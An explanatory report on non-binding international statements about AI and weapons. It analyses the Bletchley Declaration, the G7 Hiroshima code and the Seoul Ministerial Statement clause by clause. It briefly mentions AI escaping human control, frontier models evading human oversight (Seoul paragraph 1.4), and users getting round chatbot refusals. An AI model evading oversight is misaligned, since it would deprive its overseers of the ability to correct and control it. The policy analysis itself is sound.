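# International statements on AI and weapons: what states promise, how risks are chosen, and what follows

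## What these statements are and how to read them

Since 2023, governments have endorsed a series of public texts on artificial intelligence and weapons. Some contain warnings that AI could help people make chemical, biological or other weapons. Others deal with the AI that armed forces put into weapons they already hold. These texts are non-binding statements, not treaties. A government endorses one by publicly putting the state's name to it, which creates no legal duty under treaty law.

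A typical clause comes from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, which ministers from 27 states and a European Union representative issued on 22 May 2024. Paragraph 1.3 concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The ministers "recognize" that "severe risks could be posed by" a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. They also affirm that acting in line with international law still matters, and name the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC) and UN Security Council Resolution 1540.

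Paragraph 1.3 creates no new duties for the states that endorsed it in Seoul. Its words about risk record a shared opinion, and its words about law refer to duties that come from elsewhere.

### What makes a text non-binding

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, took up non-binding agreements in 2023 and provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on them in 2026. As Santalova reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, the Commission defines non-binding agreements as written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations, and have no other binding effect, under international law. Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on whether the participants intended it to be.

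A text is easiest to classify when its participants expressly deny that it has legal force. The Commission calls such a clause "normally sufficient" to show that the text is not binding. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained the word "normally" on behalf of the drafting committee by noting that other provisions, such as a clause on settling disputes, might contradict the disclaimer.

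The Seoul ministers wrote no disclaimer, so a reader must infer their intention from other evidence. The Commission has postponed its list of indicators until 2027, but Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, had already compiled the practices of many foreign ministries. In non-binding texts, Portugal uses "will" and "decide" instead of the treaty terms "shall" and "agree", and "signatories" instead of "parties". Malaysia makes nearly the same distinction. Colombia leaves clauses on ratification and entry into force out of its non-binding texts. The Seoul text is clearly non-binding by these tests, since it doesn't use "shall" or "agree" and has no clause on ratification, entry into force or disputes.

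Lawyers differ on how to read an agreement that doesn't say whether it is binding. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, observe that in practice people assume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Some members of the Commission reject any presumption either way. Drafters may also have reasons not to address the question explicitly. According to *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to an explicit statement that the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and human rights in Europe, was not a treaty. The conference participants instead conveyed this indirectly, by specifying that the Act was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty.

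The difference matters when a state breaks its promise. Under a treaty, an injured state can make a legal claim, demand reparation and, within limits, retaliate, whereas under a non-binding statement it can complain and apply political pressure. Each summit in this field builds on the one before, but repeating a non-binding statement does not in itself make it binding. Forteau cites the tribunal in the South China Sea arbitration between the Philippines and China, which reached this conclusion about aspirational political statements repeated across many documents.

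Non-binding texts can still have some legal relevance. Courts may use them as evidence of how states understand an existing treaty, and over time the texts can contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. A statement on AI and chemical weapons might therefore help a lawyer interpret the CWC, although the governments at Seoul were a small fraction of that treaty's 193 parties.

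### Why governments choose such texts

The obvious reason to issue a statement rather than negotiate a treaty is speed. The CWC took more than a decade to negotiate, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The Seoul ministers met about six months after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and their statement was complete on the day they issued it because no parliament had to ratify it. According to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure, British ministers have no duty to notify Parliament of such political commitments, and the House has no established way to debate them.

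Governments also want room to change course. Forteau reports that some states, in written replies to the Commission, described flexibility and informality as the core value of non-binding agreements. The argument has some force for AI. In May 2024 the Seoul ministers could hardly have written a precise legal duty about dangerous models, because they were still looking for partners to help them work out at what point a model becomes dangerous.

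And some governments don't want to be held to anything. Abbott and colleagues note that states often turn to softer arrangements where they dispute the norms and guard their sovereignty. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that soft law has advantages and that states and other actors often prefer it. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because a government that wants room to learn will endorse the same sentence as one that wants room to do nothing.

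### Who is speaking

A summit declaration comes from the leaders themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the leaders of ten states and the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The ministerial statement issued the next day had the support of 27 states, so the lower-ranking officials' text had much wider support. Nobody needs formal authority to agree to a non-binding statement, but rank would have had legal consequences for a treaty. International law presumes that a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the country, while a technology minister normally needs a formal document of authority.

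A chair's statement carries much less weight because it expresses only the views of the host, who writes it, and the other governments in the room have not endorsed it. Hosts often issue one when the participants cannot agree on a common text. The Bletchley summit produced a chair's statement on safety testing. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders wrote of "acknowledging" that statement, which falls well short of adopting it.

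The initiators of an open call publish a text and then invite others to join, sometimes companies and civil-society groups as well as states. The 2019 Christchurch Call on terrorist content online, for example, contains separate promises for governments and internet companies. Supporters can keep joining, so any count of them needs a date. The Commission's definition covers only states, their organs and international organisations, so it excludes a company's signature.

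### Obligation, precision and delegation

The label "non-binding" covers both a detailed accord with a follow-up body and a paragraph of polite generalities. Abbott and colleagues draw finer distinctions by rating a commitment on three measures, each of which can be high or low regardless of the others.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states, making their behaviour subject to the rules, procedures and arguments of international law. From strongest to weakest, the levels are unconditional legal duties, duties with escape clauses, exhortations, recommendations, and texts that include an express denial of legal intent.

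Precision is how clearly a rule specifies what a state should do. The most precise rules leave only narrow questions of interpretation, while the least precise make it impossible to determine whether a state's conduct complies. A precise rule is not necessarily demanding. Abbott and colleagues point out that if drivers normally go 50 miles an hour, a sign that reads "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a speed limit of 55.

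Delegation is the authority states give third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. It ranges from a forum for talks, through monitoring and publicity, to courts that issue binding judgments.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on obligation, precision and delegation. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise but not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude compliance from the definition, so a low score describes the form of a promise, not whether states keep it.

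### The ladder of verbs

Non-binding statements always carry little legal obligation, and their clauses differ mostly in the operative verb, which determines how much the states promise. The list below orders these verbs from weakest to strongest, with examples from the ministers' statement at the AI Seoul Summit.

| Operative verb | What the endorsing states do | Seoul example |
|---|---|---|
| recognise, acknowledge, note | agree that something is so | AI could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons |
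| affirm, stress | stand behind a principle, often an old one | the continuing importance of the CWC and BWC |
| encourage | ask somebody else to act | developers should assess and reduce harms |
| seek, aim | name a direction of effort | safety work that is compatible across countries |
| intend, plan | announce their own future action | identifying thresholds of severe risk |
| resolve | declare a decision to act | advancing further scientific reports on AI risk |
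| commit | give their word | promoting AI education |

No treaty or court sets this order, and drafters do not always choose their verbs that carefully. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, a set of guidelines for the states of the Americas, warns that there are "no magic words" that turn a text into a treaty. Even "shall", the standard verb of legal duty, is much weaker in a phrase like "shall work towards".

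The action a state promises matters as much as the verb it uses. The Seoul ministers use the strongest verb, "committed", for supporting advances in AI technologies, which no one could fail to do. The safety paragraphs never use "commit". On risk thresholds, the ministers only "plan to collaborate", but that clause names a product (proposals) and a target date (before the next summit in France).

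Readers who skip the verbs can easily misread these statements, even if they helped write them. In a press release at the close of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, UK government officials announced that 27 nations "commit to work together" on those risks. Computer Weekly reported in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that the same states were about to "set red lines".

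### What the law already forbids

Making these weapons was illegal long before AI became a concern. Parties to the CWC promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The treaty defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that use. Each party must also ban the same acts by people on its territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects compliance.

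The BWC, in force since 1975, takes a similar approach. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, nor weapons to deliver them. The parties never created a body to verify compliance.

Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, deals with non-state actors and binds every UN member. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, must adopt and enforce laws against such attempts, and must control the relevant materials.

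These prohibitions apply whatever tools a person uses, so someone who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who works from a textbook. But the three instruments contain no plain rule on whether a government must test or restrict an AI model that might give such help. The non-binding statements address this gap.

Paragraph 1.3 adds to its reminder of the law the qualifier that states should act "in accordance with each state's obligations". This accommodates states that have not joined every relevant treaty. Israel, for example, had signed but not ratified the CWC and had not joined the BWC when it endorsed the Seoul text.

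### Two clauses, graded

The sentence in paragraph 1.3 on non-state actors is a good example of a weak clause. It ranks near the bottom on obligation, because the ministers recognise a danger but don't commit to doing anything about it. It gets the lowest possible score on precision, because no act or omission by a government could count as a breach. The description of the danger is also loose, since it gives no measure for "meaningfully" and two governments could disagree about whether the same model qualifies. The sentence scores close to zero on delegation, because the paragraph gives no outside body the job of deciding which models are dangerous.

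Article I of the CWC covers one of the same weapons but is at the other end of the scale. Each party "undertakes never under any circumstances" to do the things it lists. The obligation is legal and nearly unconditional, though a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, an exception Abbott and colleagues find in most arms control treaties. Precision is high but imperfect, and states have argued for years over which chemicals police forces may use. Delegation is substantial for an arms control treaty. OPCW inspectors can visit declared sites and, at a party's request, other places. The organisation is not a court, but its member states can together suspend a party's rights under the treaty, as they did with Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

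### Two subjects under one name

"AI and weapons" covers two different problems, which governments sometimes mix in a single text. One is AI that helps people outside government, such as terrorists or lone individuals, obtain weapons they could not otherwise make. The other is AI that states build into their own weapons, for example to pick targets or process warnings of a nuclear attack.

Paragraph 1.3 concerns only the first problem, because it refers to "non-state actors". It would not cover a government that used AI in a secret chemical weapons programme, although the CWC would still forbid the programme.

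The politics differ too. Almost every government would like to keep nerve agents away from terrorists, and much of the work falls on AI developers, who have to test their models and build in safeguards. Limits on military AI fall on the governments themselves, and each has to wonder whether its rivals are observing them. Military AI is also less restricted by law. The laws of war govern how armed forces use any weapon, but no general treaty forbids states from putting AI into drones or early-warning systems. So even when many states endorse a clause on terrorists, that is little evidence of what they would accept for their own arsenals.

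### Five questions for every text

The same five questions apply to each statement in the sections that follow.

1. Who endorsed it? The answer includes the rank of the speakers, the date of the count, and the states that were present and stayed off the list.
2. Which weapons are named? A clause on chemical and biological weapons does not cover nuclear ones, and one on non-state actors does not cover armies.
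3. What is promised? The operative verb and its object have to be read together.
4. By when? A date lets outsiders see that a promise has lapsed. Without one, a government can always reply that the work continues.
5. Who checks? It may be an inspectorate, a follow-up meeting or nobody. Where states delegate no authority, Abbott and colleagues point out, the interpreters of a vague norm are usually the very governments whose conduct it is meant to govern.

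## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

The series begins with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the first AI Safety Summit. The endorsers, including the United States and China, were especially concerned about misuse of AI, or loss of control over it, in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention weapons. The events that led to this wording began about twenty months earlier, in chemistry.

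### From a drug company to the Senate

Switzerland runs a conference series called Spiez CONVERGENCE, where scientists and arms control officials look for research that could affect the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to the 2021 meeting. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues at the company used software that normally searches for medicines to search for poisons. The software proposed thousands of molecules overnight, some of them known chemical weapons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The team published the finding in March 2022 and later briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. King's College London (2022), where one of the co-authors worked, publicised the paper as a "wake-up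 call" for people who use AI to discover drugs.

The demonstration had clear limits because the team did not make or test any of the molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that much of what looks possible in theory fails in practice. She thought new regulation might be premature. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) came from the two Swiss institutions that organise the conference. It points out that any new poison would still count as a chemical weapon if someone used it as one, and that using long-known agents remains easier than inventing new ones.

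Urbina's team had also used a specialised chemistry model, whereas the governments at Bletchley were worried about general-purpose models and biology. Any influence of the team's work on those governments is an inference, but the record shows that White House science staff had heard the argument about AI and weapons well before the White House dealt with chatbots.

In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted voluntary commitments, which the White House set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have "red teams" test their new models by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The list of risks to test for begins with "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as ways a system could "lower barriers to entry" for people seeking weapons. Cyberattack comes second, and the list later includes models that copy themselves, and bias and discrimination. The promise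 applied only to models more powerful than any then released.

Four days after the announcement, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by when they would arise. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, and loss of control was a more distant risk. He wanted the senators to focus on the next two to three years, when he expected AI to make large-scale destruction easier, especially through biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply the specialised knowledge needed for a biological attack. Models at the time could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating, he saw a substantial risk that later models would supply all of it unless developers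 added safeguards. He suspected similar dangers in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains.

The public could not check much of this. Amodei described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, which is understandable given the subject. The study itself had found only early signs of risk, and the alarming part was extrapolated from them. But the argument reached its intended audience. Amodei reported that officials he had briefed found the results "disquieting", and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* described worry in both parties.

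Amodei led with biological risks, which were near enough to legislate on and frightening enough to hold attention at a hearing. He explained that long-term risks such as loss of control were too abstract for policymakers to address directly, so it might be best to start with nearer dangers "that serve as practice for them".

### What Britain put on the agenda

The UK government chose the summit's subject. In its public guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it limited the discussion to two categories of risk: misuse, for example by someone whom AI helps with "biological or cyber-attacks", and loss of control over advanced systems. It justified this by arguing that only a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier, and that other international bodies were already working on the rest.

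The companies had a way to influence this choice. From early September the prime minister's two representatives held talks with other governments and leading AI developers, and the guide's definition of frontier AI drew partly on definitions that companies used. Officials also welcomed "voluntary measures" that partner countries had identified, probably the White House commitments, which they did not name. My guess is that the July list reached British officials this way.

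The Japan Times (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on a draft communiqué of 16 October, which Britain had circulated to the countries attending. The draft already set out particular concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October. These two dangers were therefore identified before ministers met at Bletchley Park.

The UK government published *Frontier AI*, its main account of the evidence, on the day the declaration's wording was due to be final. *Frontier AI* was a discussion paper, not official policy, and its language was plainer than the diplomats'. It warned that frontier AI could help people design biological or chemical weapons, but acknowledged how little was known. Experts disagreed about the size of the biological risk. Chatbots could give tailored scientific instructions, but it was unclear whether they added anything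 to a web search, because no study had yet controlled for that. The paper said that current systems had a limited effect on chemical and biological security, and that serious obstacles remained in the laboratory.

The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer than the evidence on the other danger that the governments named, which was largely a forecast. Criminals were already using AI to impersonate people and steal login details, and members of underground forums claimed that ChatGPT had helped them rebuild malware. But the authors thought that current models gave attackers limited help, because the answers were so often wrong. The use of AI in cyberattacks was therefore still a nuisance, though it was likely to grow.

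Attendees had other material besides the paper. A minister later told the UK Parliament that the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, a team set up to study advanced models, gave demonstrations at the summit. Downing Street stressed in its press release of 25 October, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), that the reports it was publishing drew on intelligence assessments. Outsiders could not evaluate the demonstrations or the intelligence assessments.

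### Biotechnology, without a weapon

The key passage of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is in the fourth paragraph. The endorsing states write that "substantial risks may arise" from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems of control. They are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and are also concerned about risks that frontier AI "may amplify", such as disinformation. In the next sentence, they warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

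In this sentence, the endorsers treat disinformation as an old problem that AI could make worse, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields in which AI might itself do harm. "Such as" leaves both lists open, so a government could argue that the paragraph covers nuclear or chemical risks, although neither word appears. The words "weapon", "terrorist" and "non-state actor" are also absent, and the endorsers do not refer to the BWC or the CWC.

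The missing words were used in the same building on the same day, 1 November, in a discussion of misuse chaired by François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with each chair, lists as the first point of that discussion that the latest models make it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to do things including "designing biological or chemical weapons". This is more confident than the discussion paper of a week earlier, but it comes from a chair's summary, not from a text that governments endorsed.

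The softer word, "biotechnology", appears to have helped the endorsing governments in several ways. They did not have to agree that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon, which the host's own paper described as disputed. They also kept the BWC out of the discussion. Brackmann and colleagues had noted in 2022 that accusations about biological weapons programmes were becoming fiercer. Governments would have found "biological weapons" an awkward phrase in that climate, and most of them want to attract the biotechnology industry.

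The word also leaves open who might do the harm. Britain had planned a summit about misuse by non-state actors, but a government can apply the Declaration to terrorists, a careless laboratory, a rival state or an AI system acting outside human control. This made the sentence easy to endorse but almost useless for deciding whether anyone has ignored it.

The Declaration's list of examples omits the danger that Urbina and his colleagues had demonstrated, because a nerve agent is a product of chemistry and only a loose reading of "biotechnology" would include it.

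### Whether China changed the wording

China's presence plausibly explains the mildness of the declaration as a whole. Fortune (2023) called the text a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals" with conflicting legal systems, and found few firm commitments in it. There is little evidence on whether China's presence also explains the choice of "biotechnology", and some of it suggests otherwise.

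Someone softened Britain's draft after 16 October. It referred to the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, but the final text refers to their "most significant capabilities". According to The National (2023), the draft also referred to specialised AI with "dangerous capabilities", which the endorsers changed to "capabilities that cause harm". The word "dangerous" does not appear in the final Declaration. Neither report identifies who asked for the changes, and 28 countries had an interest in the text.

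"Biotechnology", however, was already in the British draft. The drafters may have chosen it with Beijing in mind, or they may have wanted a word that India, Brazil and all the other countries would accept without objection. They also changed the British guide's "cyber-attacks" to "cybersecurity", which suggests a general preference for mild terms more than a special sensitivity about biology.

In public, China pressed two other points, neither of them about biology. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, defended the open release of AI models and the right of all nations to develop the technology. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took the second point as a reference to US limits on chip exports, which Washington had tightened two weeks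 earlier.

Fewer governments met on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China is not among them. The list shows that the hosts held practical talks about testing models with a smaller group, but not what effect China had on the Declaration a day earlier.

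### What the signatories agreed to do

Four times the endorsing states "resolve" to do something, but what follows the verb is always some form of cooperation, support or dialogue. Their plans come to this:

- identify the AI safety risks they share, and build a scientific understanding of them that keeps up with the technology
- build risk-based policies in their own countries, including more transparency from developers, tools for safety testing, and expertise within government
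- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

The policies in the second item are "respective" ones, and states will collaborate on them "as appropriate", since their approaches "may differ". The endorsers come closest to promising action on frontier risks, but they use the same qualifier there, agreeing to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". A government could therefore study the risks, do nothing about them, and still keep its commitment.

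The states affirm that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing, but the declaration does not require anyone to test them. It also encourages developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed the breadth of agreement, from Kenya to China. But in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he argued that the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps afterwards, and he wanted the next summit to agree on international standards and monitoring.

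The promise to meet again was the easiest to verify. According to the UK government's press release announcing the agreement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host a full summit a year later.

### The G7 code of the same week

Two days before the Declaration, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had endorsed a text that does name weapons. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* came out of AI talks that Japan began during its year as G7 chair. Its list of risks to test for begins with "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" (CBRN) risks, which the governments describe as the ways AI can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", to developing,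 designing, acquiring or using weapons.

Most of this clause comes from the White House commitments of July, often word for word, so the wording itself proves the link, unlike in the British case. The G7 added nuclear risks and non-state actors. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement of support from the developer Inflection AI, presents the code as building on the July promises and extending them beyond the United States.

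The promise was weaker in the code than it had been in July. The companies had agreed then to give the listed risks "significant attention", but under the code organisations "commit to devote attention" to them "as appropriate". The wording is also odd, because the governments are writing commitments for companies that had not yet made any. The code is voluntary guidance, and the leaders only "welcome" it (G7, 2023). Their own promise, which has no counterpart in the Declaration, was smaller and more definite. They "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools that would help hold organisations to the code.

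All seven G7 governments also endorsed the Declaration. On Monday they had listed four kinds of weapons risk, but on Wednesday they accepted the milder wording "biotechnology". Their view of the danger is very unlikely to have changed in two days, but the documents differed in two ways. The Declaration needed the consent of 21 more countries, including China. It was also a statement by states about a danger to states, whereas the code is a list of instructions for others. Either difference could explain the milder wording, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. It does rule out a lack of vocabulary as the explanation.

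### The complaint about present harms

Many people thought Britain had focused on the wrong risks. Civil society groups complained that the organisers had shut them out, Fortune reported. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who supported work on frontier risks, warned that this work must not draw effort away from addressing unfair and opaque systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable people. Rashik Parmar, head of BCS, the British professional body for computing, welcomed the Declaration's mention of disinformation. In ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, he called disinformation "more pressing than speculation about existential risk".

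The organisers denied that they meant to play down misinformation, discrimination or job losses. The UK government said that domestic policy and existing international bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima Process, could handle those issues best, and that the summit should not duplicate their work. The organisers had limited the meeting to about 100 people to keep it focused, and held public events beforehand for everyone else. Downing Street added that election disruption, bias, crime and online safety were also on the programme.

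One of the first day's discussions dealt with AI's effects on society, and its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, applied the organisers' language to present harms. According to the UK government's summary, her group concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". A paragraph of the Declaration itself calls issues of fairness, privacy and bias "critically important".

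But the reply is only partly convincing. In the Declaration, the states mostly welcome other people's efforts on present harms, while their joint agenda is explicitly "for addressing frontier AI risk". The UK government, as host, gave the same ranking in its closing chair's statement, which recorded that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". The G7 code also suggests that the governments did not have to choose between present harms and frontier risks, since it lists bias, discrimination and threats to democracy alongside CBRN weapons.

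The critics seem to have objected mainly to worries about loss of control. Parmar objected to speculation about existential risk, and the charge that such worries distract from present harms appears in the British discussion paper's chapter on losing control of AI. Biological and cyber misuse drew less criticism. That may have helped get these two fields into a sentence that 28 countries could endorse, though reporting on the summit quotes no participant saying so.

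### The five questions

1. **Who endorsed it?** 28 countries and the European Union did so on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The Declaration gives no names or ranks. At the opening session the US commerce secretary and a Chinese vice-minister shared the stage. The list is headed "countries represented", so it gives no sign of whether anyone attended and declined.
2. **Which weapons are named?** None. The endorsers name cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of special concern, and disinformation as a risk that AI may amplify. They do not mention military AI.
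3. **What is promised?** Cooperation to understand frontier risks, national policies that may differ, support for research, and action "as appropriate".
4. **By when?** The only date is 2024, for the next meeting. Governments kept that promise in Seoul in May.
5. **Who checks?** Nobody. The endorsers set up no secretariat, no reporting duty and no review of one another's policies.

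## The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024

On 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union met in Seoul. Their statement referred to "chemical or biological weapons", where the states at Bletchley had written "biotechnology". In a promise that was new since Bletchley, they planned to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the whole text, which has a short preamble, six paragraphs on safety, seven on innovation and inclusivity, and four, numbered W1 to W4, on what should happen next.

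### Who endorsed it, and where China stood

The Seoul summit was smaller than Bletchley. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The hosts, South Korea and Britain, invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul statement, 25 had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The other two were Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil, Ireland and China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not endorse the Seoul statement.

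The UK government wrote that China took part in person and joined the discussions on AI safety. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, and the regulatory news service MLex, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), reported that China did not sign the statement. The Australian Government counted 27 countries at the summit besides Australia, for a total of 28, which matches the 27 endorsers plus China. If that count is right, China was the only country there that did not endorse the statement.

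None of these accounts explains why China did not join. China may have disliked the references to human rights law or to outside testing of models. It may also have been unwilling to join a text that built on a leaders' session it was not invited to.

India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia accepted "biotechnology" at Bletchley in November and "biological weapons" in Seoul in May, so it is hard to argue that a large and mixed group of states could have agreed only on the milder term. This makes China's presence at Bletchley a somewhat more plausible explanation for the wording there. But six months of further talks could also have changed minds, and Britain had put "biotechnology" in its draft before the final bargaining began.

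### The safety paragraphs, verb by verb

The table lists, in order, the main clauses of the safety paragraphs and of paragraphs W2 and W3. The last column shows each verb's place on the seven-step ladder from "recognise" (1) to "commit" (7).

| Paragraph | Operative verb | What follows it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | encourage | "all relevant actors" should be open and accountable, and seek to assess and reduce harms | 3 |
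| 1.2 | recognise | governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage risk, and in promoting outside evaluations | 1 |
| 1.2 | acknowledge | governments have a role, with others, in identifying thresholds of severe risk | 1 |
| 1.3 | recognise | help with chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks | 1 |
| 1.3 | affirm, stress | international law and multilateral discussion remain important | 2 |
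| 1.4 | recognise, note, acknowledge | evading human oversight could pose severe risks; more data and prevention are necessary | 1 |
| 1.5 | acknowledge, recognise | dialogue with developers matters, and so does safety at every stage | 1 |
| 1.6 | affirm | AI safety institutes have a unique role | 2 |
| 1.6 | plan | sharing test data "as appropriate", and writing testing guidelines together | 5 |
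| 1.6 | aim | safety work that is compatible across countries | 4 |
| W2 | resolve | advancing future scientific reports on AI risk | 6 |
| W3 | plan | identifying thresholds and defining dangerous capabilities | 5 |

In paragraphs 1.1 to 1.6, "we" is the subject of sixteen operative verbs, nine of them on the lowest step. Only paragraph 1.1 contains a request for anyone else to act, and that request is addressed to nearly everyone. The paragraph opens with "It is imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", which is worded like an order but doesn't identify who should carry it out.

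Paragraph 1.2 is weakly worded, but it matters because the ministers describe the work as partly theirs. At Bletchley, the states had stressed the developers' responsibility. Here the ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing risk, and an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed in their countries that could pose severe risks. A government that left all testing to companies would break no promise, but its conduct would be hard to reconcile with this statement. The frameworks concern only "commercially or publicly available" models, so they do not cover systems that an army or intelligence service builds for itself.

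The same paragraph lists many factors that assessors "may" consider but don't have to, including a model's capabilities, its tendencies, its safeguards, how many people it reaches and what larger system it is part of. An assessor who followed the list could not judge a model by its capabilities alone.

Paragraph 1.6 is the only safety paragraph that contains plans. They concern the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and are loose enough that an institute could say it had followed them after sharing one dataset.

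### What paragraph 1.3 covers

The paragraph on weapons begins with how to assess a frontier model, which "may involve" defining and measuring capabilities that could pose severe risks "in context and without appropriate mitigations". Such an assessment would therefore consider what the model could do if its safeguards were missing or inadequate. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be able to answer them if a user gets round the refusals, or if a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards.

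The ministers then turn to chemical and biological weapons, and to models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors in advancing" a project to arm themselves with them or to carry out an attack. This wording covers only meaningful help to non-state actors, but it includes help with acquiring and using the weapons as well as making them.

"Meaningfully" excludes help too small to matter. Without that word, the sentence would cover every general-purpose model, because any chatbot, like any encyclopedia, can explain what a nerve agent does to the body. Researchers usually measure such help as uplift, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only their ordinary tools. The ministers chose no baseline for this comparison, though the same model might be useless to a trained chemist and a great help to a beginner. They also do not say whether many small contributions can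 add up to a meaningful one, for example if a model improves each user's chances by a tiny amount but is open to millions of users.

The word "advancing," by contrast, lowers the threshold. If a model gets a group past one obstacle that had stopped them, it has advanced the project, even if it does not take them all the way to a working weapon.

The ministers left "non-state actors" undefined, but they cite the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That covers a lone attacker, a terrorist group, a company, and an official acting without the government's knowledge, but not national weapons programmes. A militia that a government secretly pays is harder to classify, because lawyers could dispute whether a state can lawfully authorise work on a banned weapon at all. The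 choice of attacker also affects how models are tested. A group without a state's laboratories and staff needs help with basic tasks, whereas a state's scientists would gain only from a much more capable model, so a test built around paragraph 1.3 would reveal little about how much a model could help them.

The ministers' phrase "development, production, acquisition or use" runs from a weapon's design to its use in an attack. "Acquisition" includes help that involves hardly any science, such as advice on how to steal a pathogen or deceive a supplier. The CWC's list is longer, since its parties also promise not to stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons, and the Security Council added possession and transport for non-state actors. A model that helped a smuggler move a finished weapon would therefore not clearly fall under the ministers' list, although its help to the buyer would count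 as help with acquisition.

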